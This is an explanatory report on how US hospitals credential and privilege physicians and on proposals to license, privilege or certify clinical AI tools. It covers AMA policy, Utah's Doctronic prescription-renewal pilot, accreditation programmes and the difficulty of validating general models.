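# Hospital credentialing and privileging of physicians as a model for overseeing clinical AI

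## How hospitals decide what a physician may do

Clinical AI tools are software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out diagnosis, treatment or other patient care. Some health lawyers, physicians and former officials have proposed that hospitals oversee these tools roughly as they oversee physicians, by examining each tool, allowing it a defined set of tasks, watching its first cases and continuing to review its results. The proposals are based on two linked procedures that US hospitals already use for doctors. In credentialing, the hospital checks a practitioner's licence, training, experience and record with the bodies that issued or hold them. In privileging, it decides which services or procedures that practitioner may perform there.

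Credentialing and privileging both come after licensure, which is a state's permission to practise medicine. A licence is broad, and Olszyk (2024) points out in *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO* that it does not establish competence to perform a specific procedure in a specific hospital. Early American hospitals asked for little beyond a licence and a letter of introduction. The requirements grew over the following century, partly because patients sued.

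### What makes the process compulsory

A hospital that wants Medicare payment must meet the federal Conditions of Participation, two of which govern credentialing and privileging. One of them, 42 CFR 482.12, reprinted in the Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, makes the governing board legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. The board appoints medical staff members after considering the recommendations of existing members. It must ensure that the selection criteria are individual character, competence, training, experience and judgment, and it may not let privileges depend solely on certification by a specialty body.

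The companion rule, 42 CFR 482.22 (*Condition of participation*, 2020), requires an organized medical staff, a body of the hospital's practitioners that governs itself under board-approved bylaws. The staff must examine candidates' credentials, make recommendations to the board and "periodically" appraise its own members, though the rule sets no interval. *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary from NAMSS, the association of people who run credentialing offices, explains that in practice every hospital patient must be under the care of a practitioner with privileges, or of someone whom a member of the medical staff directly supervises.

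Most of the detailed requirements come from accreditation. A hospital can show that it meets the Medicare conditions by earning accreditation from an approved private body, the best known being the Joint Commission. In the Joint Commission's requirements for 2026, the entries on credentials and periodic evaluation cite the Medicare rules behind them. The entries on supervised trials of new privileges and on hearings cite none, so these are the accreditor's own additions to the Medicare rules. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that from June 16, 2027 a federal rule will require accreditors to match their baseline standards to the Medicare conditions. It is unclear how accreditors will then treat medical staff requirements that go further, such as these.

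### From application to board decision

Under UC San Diego Health's *Medical Staff Credentials Policy* (2023), a general surgeon applying to join needs an unrestricted California licence, a federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs, liability insurance and, with some exceptions, board certification or current eligibility for it. The applicant must prove that they meet these requirements. Staff do not process incomplete files, and an application counts as withdrawn if the applicant does not answer a request for more information within 30 days.

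Staff then verify the surgeon's claims with the primary source, meaning the body that issued the credential. Under Stanford Health Care's *Credentialing and Privileging of Medical Staff and AHP/APP* (2023), the licensing board confirms the licence, and the medical school and residency programme, or a national database, confirm the training. Insurers supply five years of malpractice claims, and other hospitals confirm five years of clinical work. The applicant must explain in writing any gap of 90 days or more. Someone also checks the applicant's photo identification to guard against impostors. Olszyk recounts a case in which a patient died under the care of a fugitive who had no medical qualifications and was practising under a false name.

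The hospital queries the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential clearinghouse for reports of malpractice payments, convictions and adverse actions against practitioners. It can learn from these reports about problems elsewhere that the applicant did not disclose.

The file then moves through the hospital in a fixed order. UC San Diego calls its department chairs service chiefs.

| Who | What they do with the file | Power |
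|---|---|---|
| Medical staff office | Verifies the information and assembles the file | Prepares only |
| Department chair | Judges whether the surgeon qualifies for appointment and for each privilege requested | Recommends |
| Credentials committee | Reviews the file and the chair's opinion | Recommends |
| Medical executive committee | Advises for or against, or defers, and gives reasons | Recommends |
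| Governing board | Adopts, rejects or modifies the recommendation, or sends it back | Decides |

Physicians therefore provide the clinical judgment, while the board holds legal authority. The Joint Commission requires that most voting members of the executive committee be licensed physicians in active practice at the hospital. At UC San Diego, the executive committee cannot block an application by delaying. If it has not acted within 45 days of the credentials committee's recommendation, the board may give notice and act alone.

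Hospitals can grant privileges faster in some cases. The board can delegate decisions on uncomplicated applications to a committee of at least two of its voting members. If medical staff leaders recommend it, the chief executive can grant temporary privileges for up to 120 days to an applicant who has a clean record and is waiting for final approval.

A hospital ordinarily decides for itself what a physician may do there, even if the physician already holds privileges at another hospital nearby. Telemedicine is the main exception. A hospital may rely on the privileging decision of the distant hospital or company that supplies the physician if a written agreement sets out the terms. The distant site's process must be at least consistent with the hospital's own, the physician must hold a licence that the patient's state issues or recognizes, and the hospital must report adverse events and complaints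 to the distant site.

### What a privilege covers

Practitioners may do only what their privileges list, so a surgeon who belongs to the medical staff still needs privileges to operate. Some hospitals itemize every procedure. Olszyk instead recommends core privileges, which cover the broad competencies of a specialty in one grant and avoid a "laundry list". Procedures that require further training fall outside the core and have their own criteria. At Stanford, for instance, any physician who will use fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging, in the operating room needs a separate certificate.

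Each clinical service at UC San Diego writes its own criteria, subject to approval by the executive committee and the board. The service also judges whether an applicant performs enough procedures each year to keep the skill. If an existing member has fewer than five instances of patient care in two years, the service chief may require at least ten cases under observation.

For the surgeon in the example, core privileges would cover ordinary abdominal operations, and robotic surgery would need an additional request. Under Stanford's policy, the surgeon would submit a privilege form with evidence of training or experience, and staff would check the licence, drug registration and Data Bank again. The request would then go through the same chain to the board. At UC San Diego, the number of supervised robotic cases depends on the service chief and criteria specific to the procedure. Joint Commission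 rules also require a hospital to establish, before granting any privilege, that it has or will soon have the space, equipment, staff and money to support it.

Hospitals do not always hold practitioners to these limits. *Joint Commission Update 2026*, a slide presentation on inspection findings (Vargas, 2026), describes physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who gave sedation or joint injections without the relevant privilege. At some hospitals, whole groups of contracted radiologists or cardiologists had never gone through the process.

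### The first cases

A trial period begins once the board approves a privilege. The Joint Commission requires focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), a time-limited review of the practitioner's work, for every newly granted privilege. Board certification, documented experience and reputation do not exempt a practitioner, as Vargas emphasizes. UC San Diego's policy, however, allows a waiver if a privilege is new to the hospital but already part of the member's practice. The service chief may request the waiver from the credentials committee, and the executive committee and board must approve it. This is hard to reconcile with the Joint Commission's position.

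Hospitals usually evaluate newcomers by proctoring, in which a colleague who already holds the privilege observes them. A new member at UC San Diego must normally complete at least ten proctored procedures within 90 days. Stanford Health Care's *Initial Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (IFPPE) for New Providers, New Privileges* (2024) lets each service choose between direct observation and review of medical records, and keeps newcomers on provisional status until the evaluation is complete.

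A proctor has a narrower job than a supervisor. At UC San Diego, the proctor observes, records and reports, and has no duty to intervene in a deficient performance unless the patient's health or safety is threatened. The report goes into the hospital's confidential peer review record. The first surgeon to use a robot at a hospital has no colleague there who holds the privilege, so the service chief may pick a proctor with similar training and enough experience.

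The policy treats surgeons who perform too few cases differently from those who perform them badly. A surgeon who cannot complete the required number in time may ask for one 30-day extension. If the cases are still incomplete after that, the policy treats the surgeon as having voluntarily resigned the privilege, with no right to a hearing. If the surgeon completes the cases but performs badly, the hospital may revoke the privilege, and the surgeon can then use the hearing procedures where they apply.

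### Continuing review and reappointment

After the trial, the hospital continues to review performance data for everyone who holds privileges, a process called ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE). Each department decides what data to collect, with the medical staff's approval, and the hospital must use the results when deciding whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege.

Hospitals often struggle with ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), the part of privileging that is supposed to catch a decline in a physician's performance, and this matters to anyone who takes privileging as a model. According to Vargas, Joint Commission inspectors recorded medical staff deficiencies in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025, and three of the four most frequent concerned OPPE. Many hospitals tracked the same generic measures for everyone, such as completion of records, length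 of stay and readmissions, which are of little use for judging an anaesthetist or a psychiatrist. Others relied on the department chief's opinion, or reviewed the data only at reappointment although their own policies called for a review every six months. The citations cover missing documents as well as missing oversight, and they don't measure harm to patients.

Privileges also expire, and for decades the Joint Commission allowed at most two years between reappointments. NAMSS's *Three Year Reappointment Navigational Resource* (2023) records that Medicare's administrators approved a change to three years on November 2, 2022. The reasons were largely practical. The Joint Commission's *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations* (2023) put the cost at $600 to $800 per applicant and noted that the process can often take six months. The 2026 requirements keep the three-year limit, or a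 shorter period where law requires one.

According to *Urgent Update: Joint Commission Approves Three Year Appointments*, by the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, a California regulation requires medical staffs to review competence at least every two years. The firm thought it unclear whether continuous OPPE could satisfy that rule within a three-year cycle. UC San Diego and Stanford both set two-year terms in their 2023 policies. At reappointment, UC San Diego considers the member's OPPE and FPPE results, peer recommendations and, where appropriate, comparisons with aggregate data. A member who does not file the application on time loses membership without a hearing.

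### Restriction, removal and hearings

Concerns can also arise between reappointments, and hospitals often respond first with measures short of discipline. UCSF's *FPPEs*, guidance for departments at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a "for cause" FPPE that poor outcomes, patient complaints, prescribing patterns or professional conduct may trigger. UCSF does not regard this process as punishment. The department drafts an individual plan with explicit measures and dates, which may combine proctoring, coaching, coursework and changes to the clinical load. The credentials committee approves the plan before final sign-off.

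The Joint Commission requires bylaws to state the grounds and process for automatic suspension, summary suspension, and recommending that the hospital reduce or end a practitioner's privileges. A practitioner who faces an adverse decision over quality of care must be able to get a fair hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers, and then to appeal.

UC San Diego makes physicians wait five years before reapplying after a final adverse decision, including a refusal of additional privileges. If the hospital's final decision was to deny the surgeon's request for robotic surgery, the surgeon could keep operating by conventional means but could not request robotic privileges again for five years.

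### New technology: the tool first, then the user

The hospital also has to decide whether to have a surgical robot at all. Credentialing Resource Center's *Avoid negligent credentialing claims surrounding privileges for new technology and techniques* advises medical staffs to decide first whether anyone should use a new technology at their facility, and only then set the criteria for who may use it. Many new tools only modestly extend old ones and need no new privilege. A significant departure may need one, and the medical staff has to judge which kind a tool is. The hospital approves the robot as equipment and grants privileges only to the surgeon.

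Hospitals that skip the review tend to stretch a physician's existing privileges. Credentialing Resource Center Journal's *Innovation and privileging challenges for MSPs* illustrates the danger with *Candler General Hospital v. Persaud*, a 1994 case about laparoscopic surgery, which was then new. The surgeon had privileges in general abdominal surgery, and his peers respected him. The hospital had no standards for the new technique and gave him temporary privileges on the day he applied. The patient bled to death from complications. The court let her estate's suit proceed, partly because it was a question of fact whether the hospital should have done more to check his training. Such claims are called negligent credentialing claims. The journal advises hospitals to finish the privileging work before anyone schedules a patient, and preferably before marketing begins.

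It is harder to decide where the criteria should come from, because the manufacturer often knows the most about a new device and also sells it. Olszyk warns hospitals not to rely solely on device makers to train their staff. Credentialing Resource Center accepts heavy use of company training if the hospital has considered whether the training is adequate, looked at the alternatives and written down its reasons.

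## Who proposed treating clinical AI as a practitioner, and who objects

Since 2024, several groups of physicians, lawyers and former officials have argued that some AI tools, unlike surgical robots, do enough clinical work to need their own permission to practise. The debate mixes three ideas, which differ in who decides and in who or what receives the permission.

| Idea | Who decides | What the decision allows |
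|---|---|---|
| Licensing an AI | A state, a federal office or a national board | The tool may perform defined clinical functions wherever the licence applies |
| Privileging an AI | One hospital | The tool may perform specific functions in that hospital |
| Privileging the user | One hospital | A particular clinician may use the tool in that hospital |

Most of the published proposals are for licensing.

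### The case against relying on device clearance alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical AI tools as medical devices. According to Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, the FDA has cleared more than 1,000, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, gives the example of software that classifies high-risk lung lesions. Device review suits such a tool because the tool has one manufacturer and one task, which the FDA can assess before the tool goes on sale.

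Generative AI is harder to review in this way. The same model may interpret laboratory results, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's question. One company may build the underlying model, a second may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, and it is unclear who holds regulatory responsibility. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal argue that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before approval (proposal described in Craven 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). A review before sale would also miss some of the tool's later behaviour. Dattani (2025) notes in *From Software to Practitioner* that general-purpose models probably meet the definition of a medical device, yet they remain largely unregulated.

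The proposers also think that generative models fail in ways that licensing already deals with. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the Bressman article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) explain that these models are probabilistic, so their errors can resemble a clinician's gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment. They accept that existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools.

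This case is weaker on software that changes, because device regulation has already adapted to it. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, describe an FDA arrangement that lets a developer set out planned modifications in advance and then make them without a new submission for each. Open-ended use is a more serious difficulty, because a developer cannot list in advance everything a clinician might ask.

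Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI systems, particularly large language models, may make mistakes with high confidence and less predictably than people do. An examination designed for people may therefore be a poor way to predict where a model will fail.

### From examinations to a licence

Blumenthal and Patel, both former federal health officials, made an early case for treating clinical AI as a practitioner in *NEJM AI* in 2024. Vokinger, Soled and Abdulnour used medical education as a model in the same journal in 2025. Patel and Blumenthal's 2026 proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* would have a generative tool pass traditional certification examinations and then work under expert clinicians, as a doctor does in residency. The tool would later be retrained and recertified.

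Patel and Blumenthal leave open who would certify the tool. It could be the FDA or a new public-private national board with the power to certify and decertify. Neither option gives the decision to the hospital that uses the tool. They call their plan an oversight mechanism and "not a regulatory scheme", and they acknowledge that it would need extensive research and new organizations with both medical and technical competence. Patel works at Google, which develops generative models and so has a commercial interest in how they are overseen.

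Bressman and colleagues go further and propose a licence for clinical AI, preferably under a new federal digital licensing board. The FDA could still assess tools before they reach the market, which would spare developers from applying to 50 state authorities. A tool would first take "AI national board examinations" on predefined competencies. It would then enter a supervised pilot, equivalent to a residency, at a health system that has AI expertise and is nationally accredited to run such pilots.

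The licence would specify which functions the tool may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and would come with guidance on how closely a clinician must oversee each function. This arrangement is based more on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work under supervision or collaboration agreements, than on independent physicians. Every year the tool would be retested on updated benchmarks, and the board would receive measures of its clinical performance. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body could harmonize their standards. Regulators could put a tool on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would list disciplined tools in a public database.

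In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel apply the idea to AI agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their argument starts from a shortage of clinicians. Bergman argued in an interview with Penn LDI that AI that merely helps existing clinicians cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. He said only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would expand capacity.

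Bergman illustrated the process with a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant board examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed adequately, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two, and the AI would refer serious cases and any outside its scope to a human.

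A licence for one setting is closer to a hospital privilege than to a physician's licence, which is valid across a state, but a national regulator would control it. Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. The office would certify agents against benchmarks it developed with the Joint Commission, specialty boards and the body that accredits residency programmes. Federal certification would bind the states, which could still make rules on scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

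Two policy organizations want states to issue the licences. ALEC, which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would recognize autonomous clinical AI as "an independent, new class of healthcare provider", create an advisory board for it and provide for state-funded reimbursement. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) separates informational from autonomous roles and sorts uses by the seriousness of the condition. It also declares that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents, a response to expected opposition from physicians.

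### How much the proposals leave to hospitals

None of these proposals sets out a full privileging procedure for an AI. Bressman and colleagues come closest, in one row of a table comparing oversight of clinicians with oversight of generative AI. Once a tool held a licence, a health system's AI governance committee would vet its use at each site and decide its local privileges within the licensed scope. The committee would also monitor local quality measures and could revoke a privilege or deactivate the model if the tool missed set thresholds.

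The row puts the licence before local permission, as hospitals do for physicians. It omits most of the procedure in between, including the department chair's opinion, the credentials committee and the governing board's final vote. The choice of committee also matters because an AI governance committee, unlike the self-governing medical staff, has only the authority that the health system gives it. Bressman later treated the question as unsettled, asking in the Penn LDI interview what it would mean "to credential these tools locally" if models were ever licensed.

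Bergman advised health systems to set up an oversight function now that covers each tool from purchase to retirement, and to test every tool on their own patients. He did not include a step in which the medical staff grants the AI privileges.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, makes the strongest claims for the medical staff's role. AMA policy already gives organized medical staffs primary responsibility for credentialing, privileging and peer review. In 2024 the Oklahoma delegation introduced a resolution, *Augmented Intelligence and Organized Medical Staff*, on the staff's duty to protect safety as AI enters hospitals. (The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that the technology assists physicians.) A resolution becomes AMA policy only if the AMA's House of Delegates adopts it. The AMA now has a policy with the same title,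 and under its general AI policy, institutions should follow that policy when they deploy AI.

Another 2024 resolution, on the use of augmented intelligence in health care, opposed requiring physicians to use AI without giving them a say, "either individually or as a medical staff". MDedge reports in *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* that AMA delegates intensely debated two AI resolutions and a report in June 2024, then postponed a decision until November. In 2026, Matthew Gold introduced a further resolution, *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*.

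The AMA claims authority over hospital AI for the medical staff, who could exercise it in several ways, such as approving purchases or setting rules for users. The claim therefore does not amount to a proposal that the AI hold privileges.

### Credentialing the clinician who uses the tool

In a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto and colleagues suggest instead that standardized credentialing and certification of clinicians who use specific AI tools may have benefits. The surgeon would hold the permission to use a tool, as with a surgical robot.

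The paper argues that using an AI system takes a different kind of skill from using a new instrument, which mainly requires the surgeon to adapt hand and eye. With AI, the surgeon has to understand the model's limits, recognize biased output and know when to override a recommendation. Because many models are opaque, repeated use may teach the surgeon little about how they fail. The paper therefore puts more weight on certified training in a tool's known failures and appropriate uses. Hospitals could rely on specialty societies for the content of that training, much as they combine specialty board certification with their own checks on physicians.

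Hashimoto and colleagues would have a governance committee of clinicians, patients and experts in AI and informatics review the tool. They also want a chief health AI officer to vet new models and phase out those that perform badly. They would require developers to build in limits on use, because even a certified surgeon might apply a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease to someone with ulcerative colitis, a related condition.

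Hashimoto and colleagues describe certification as an "objective, binary confirmation of competence" and suggest that a surgeon who lacked it and did not tell the patient could be in breach of informed consent. They give certification more weight than Medicare or the Joint Commission gives board certification in privileging.

Training also does not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which the white paper itself identifies as a danger. Credentialing the user fits tools that advise a surgeon during an operation, but it helps little with Bergman's rural health centre, where no clinician would review each case.

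### What the editorial questions

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, two of whom edit *JAMA Internal Medicine* and its network's AI channel, call the Bressman proposal a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They doubt that licensing could replace central regulation, because someone must examine a model's specific potential for harm before anyone deploys it. They also ask who would be accountable for the AI's decisions and liable for its errors, and whether a licensing body could develop the expertise it would need.

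Bressman and colleagues' plan partly answers most of these objections. It keeps the FDA's premarket review and makes developers liable as a tool's autonomy increases, while the supervising clinician and institution remain liable for higher-risk functions. Bergman and his co-authors favor a federal statute, which would centralize control further.

The question about expertise is harder to answer because none of the proposals identifies an existing body with as much experience judging AI as medical boards have judging doctors. Bergman's plan to draw on accreditors and specialty boards would supply medical knowledge, but the office would still need people who understand how models fail.

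### The AMA's position on licensing

In March 2026 the AMA's private practice section received Roxanne Tyroch's resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*. Tyroch asked the AMA to write model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and a second model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". She cited the Cicero Institute's model legislation, a Utah pilot in which a company's AI renews prescriptions, and a congressional bill on AI prescribing.

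The delegates took a more cautious step on licensure in June 2026. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they directed the AMA to study the regulation and licensure of autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. They also adopted a policy of advocating laws requiring such tools to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy.

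By November the AMA had taken a firmer position. In a press release headlined *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* (2026), it announced a new policy and distinguished between AI as a tool that supports care and the practice of medicine. The AMA does not issue licences, so the policy binds the organization but not legislators.

The headline also does not settle the matter, because the main proposals do not require calling an AI a physician. Bressman and colleagues compare AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and ALEC proposes a separate class of provider. The June policy is the greater obstacle to both, since it would keep the AI under a physician's direction whatever it is called. The AMA has separately called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI, which would leave these tools in the regulatory category that those proposing licensing consider inadequate.

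Between the two meetings, in October 2026, the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents. Bruce (2026) reports the framework's central principle in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* and says that four questions guide its approach to liability and licensure. Like privileging, the principle ties permission to demonstrated competence. It is compatible with the November policy because an agent could earn authority to carry out defined tasks for a physician without holding a physician's licence.

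### Whether a physician must always oversee the AI

Under AMA policy, medical decisions should, with few exceptions, have a "qualified human in the loop" who can intervene or override the AI. The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. Bergman's rural health centre could not easily meet this requirement, because it would be using the AI to make up for a shortage of such physicians.

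Emanuel and his co-authors take the opposite view in *JAMA*. Their framework would let an agent act without a physician reviewing each case once the agent had passed its examinations and supervised trial. In an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel also argued that human oversight may make results worse as models become more accurate. Suppose a physician changes ten of an AI's recommendations, correcting four errors but replacing six sound recommendations with worse ones. The patients would have done better overall without the review, and as the model improves, there are fewer errors to correct.

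Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that clinicians are already burnt out and that asking them to audit every AI output is neither realistic nor sustainable. She still wants human oversight to continue, alongside strong governance and continuous validation.

The AMA replies that the evidence does not yet justify removing physicians. In a report that Henry describes, its science council found that AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes remains undetermined and pointed to opaque reasoning and invented answers. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In August 2026 the AMA released a framework on the physician's role, in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

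Emanuel concedes part of this point in his own timetable, since he was discussing a paper that projects AI will be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. Studies could supply evidence on part of the disagreement by comparing an AI alone with the same AI under physician review on each task. The AMA's argument also rests on trust and accountability, which such studies would not settle.

Bergman and his co-authors would let an AI leave close supervision after a trial period, as physicians with a new privilege do. Under the AMA's June policy, an autonomous tool would remain at the direction of the treating physician no matter how good its record became.

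## Reviewing an AI tool before it is used on patients

Hospitals are installing clinical AI tools while the debate over licences continues. A hospital that reviewed a tool as it reviews a surgeon would verify the tool's credentials, define what it may do and watch its first cases. Hospitals already do part of each step, but they have the least information for verifying credentials.

### Credentials without a licensing body

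A hospital's medical staff office can ask a licensing board, a residency programme and other hospitals about a surgeon. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a December 2025 *JAMA* commentary, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen argue that hospitals have nobody comparable to ask about software. Hospital staff committees rely on state licensing agencies instead of evaluating every physician's competence from scratch. No such agency exists for AI, so thousands of organizations must each evaluate it themselves or trust the vendor.

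The comparison somewhat overstates what a licence does, since a hospital still has to judge whether a licensed surgeon can perform a given procedure. But it is right about where the evidence comes from. Most of what a hospital relies on in a surgeon's file comes from other people, whereas most of an AI tool's file comes from the developer, who wants to sell the tool. FDA clearance is an outside check on some tools, but Cohen said in an early 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI.

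In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, published guidance for hospitals called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Under this guidance, a hospital should ask the developer how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. A model card, a standard summary of a tool's purpose, data and known limits, can contain the answers.

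This is like a good credentialing application form with no primary source to check the answers against. The two organizations say they are not validating the tools themselves. They recommend that hospitals send confidential, de-identified reports of AI safety events to an independent body, which can share the lessons, but they do not describe an equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank, where a hospital can look up a named applicant before approving them.

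### What certification and accreditation examine

Several programmes partly fill the gap, but most of them examine organizations and not products.

| Programme | What it examines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | How a hospital or health system governs its AI | Began in June 2026 |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | How a radiology facility governs, deploys and monitors AI | Ten pilot sites in 2027 |
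| Accreditation by URAC, a health care accreditor | The processes of an AI developer or user | Eight organizations by September 2026 |
| Assurance laboratories | The product | Proposal only |
| Utah's regulatory pilots | One product doing one task | Under way since January 2026 |

The Joint Commission's certification is voluntary and does not cover individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026), officials said that a hospital needs a governance structure, some kind of registry of the AI products it uses and a way to track changes to them. They deliberately left the make-up of the governance committee open, because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also handle maintenance. Hackensack Meridian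 Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

This flexibility makes the certificate attainable for small hospitals, but two certified hospitals could test the same tool with very different rigour. The same limit applies to the radiology programme, which Becker's Hospital Review's *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (2026) reported in December. Patients can learn from either certificate that a hospital has a process, but a second hospital cannot learn from it whether a tool works.

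URAC comes closer, because it designed its accreditation for developers as well as users. On *Health Care AI*, a page for developers, URAC advertises "third-party validation of safety and trustworthiness", but states in a disclaimer that accreditation confirms that a company meets standards for process and governance, and does not certify that its system is safe or effective. Hospitals should go by the disclaimer. The eight organizations that URAC had accredited by September 2026 include companies in pharmacy, virtual behavioural health and independent medical review.

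CHAI proposed a network of private assurance laboratories that would vet algorithms so that hospitals could rely on the results. The Biden administration favoured the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Palmieri and colleagues describe the concern that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and become a de facto regulator. Cohen said in his interview that the Trump administration agreed about the problem but had not fully set out its own solution.

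### Utah's waiver for one product

Utah has gone furthest in letting a specific product do a physician's task. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

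Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, the state will not enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months. The waiver covers only prescription renewals, and either side may end the arrangement at any time. The agreement expressly gives no endorsement or approval, so a hospital could study the results but could not treat the waiver as a licence.

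In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), sent the next day, describes each such agreement as a controlled test of temporary regulatory relief. That description fits the terms, so the pilot is closer to an experiment than to licensing.

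Utah added three pilots in October. They cover first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that the pilots could eventually run without human review. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's programme (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

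### How far success on one task extends

When a hospital grants core privileges, it infers much of a surgeon's ability from their training. Nobody tests the surgeon on every abdominal operation, because residency taught anatomy, how to control bleeding and when to call for help, and this knowledge carries over to unfamiliar cases. The inference has limits for people too. In the *Persaud* case, skill in open surgery did not establish skill in laparoscopy.

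A hospital can test a narrow AI tool on the one task it will perform, but a general model's good results on one task may not carry over to others. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) define a clinical AI's competence along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the AI's authority. These dimensions can be combined in billions of ways, and they argue that validating a tool at one combination provides minimal evidence about its performance at another. They cite earlier analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance when researchers tested them on outside data.

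Their argument is conceptual, and the radiology figure is mostly about moving a model to a new site, not to a new task. Taken literally, the argument would rule out any general permission, whether from a hospital or a national board, because nobody can test billions of combinations. A hospital could draw the more modest conclusion that it must measure how far a model's competence carries over. It could test a sample of tasks similar to the intended ones and widen the tool's scope only where the tool still performs well.

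Doctronic's application cited a study of urgent care to support using its AI for a different task, renewing prescriptions. The company's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study, which covered 500 telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But renewing a prescription requires the system to detect when a drug that once suited the patient no longer does, and high agreement in urgent care is only indirect evidence that it can.

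The state did limit the scope tightly. The system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. An attached list names the 192 permitted drugs, much as a hospital might itemize every procedure. But the list includes both vitamin E and drugs such as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Good performance on much of the list would therefore be little evidence of how well the system handles the most dangerous renewals.

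Software has one advantage here because a developer can build the limits into the product, while a physician can exceed the privileges listed on file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances, and that outside testers who tried to defeat the system found potential vulnerabilities. A general chatbot is harder for a hospital to limit because a clinician can type in any question.

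### When the software changes

A developer can replace the model inside an AI product overnight and keep the product's name, whereas a surgeon who takes a course is still the same applicant. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up channels through which vendors report updates that "might require an unplanned performance check", but they do not ask for a new application after each update. They also list a major loss of performance after an update among the events a hospital should treat as a safety incident. Hospitals cannot rely on a new FDA clearance to alert them to a change, because some planned changes do not need one.

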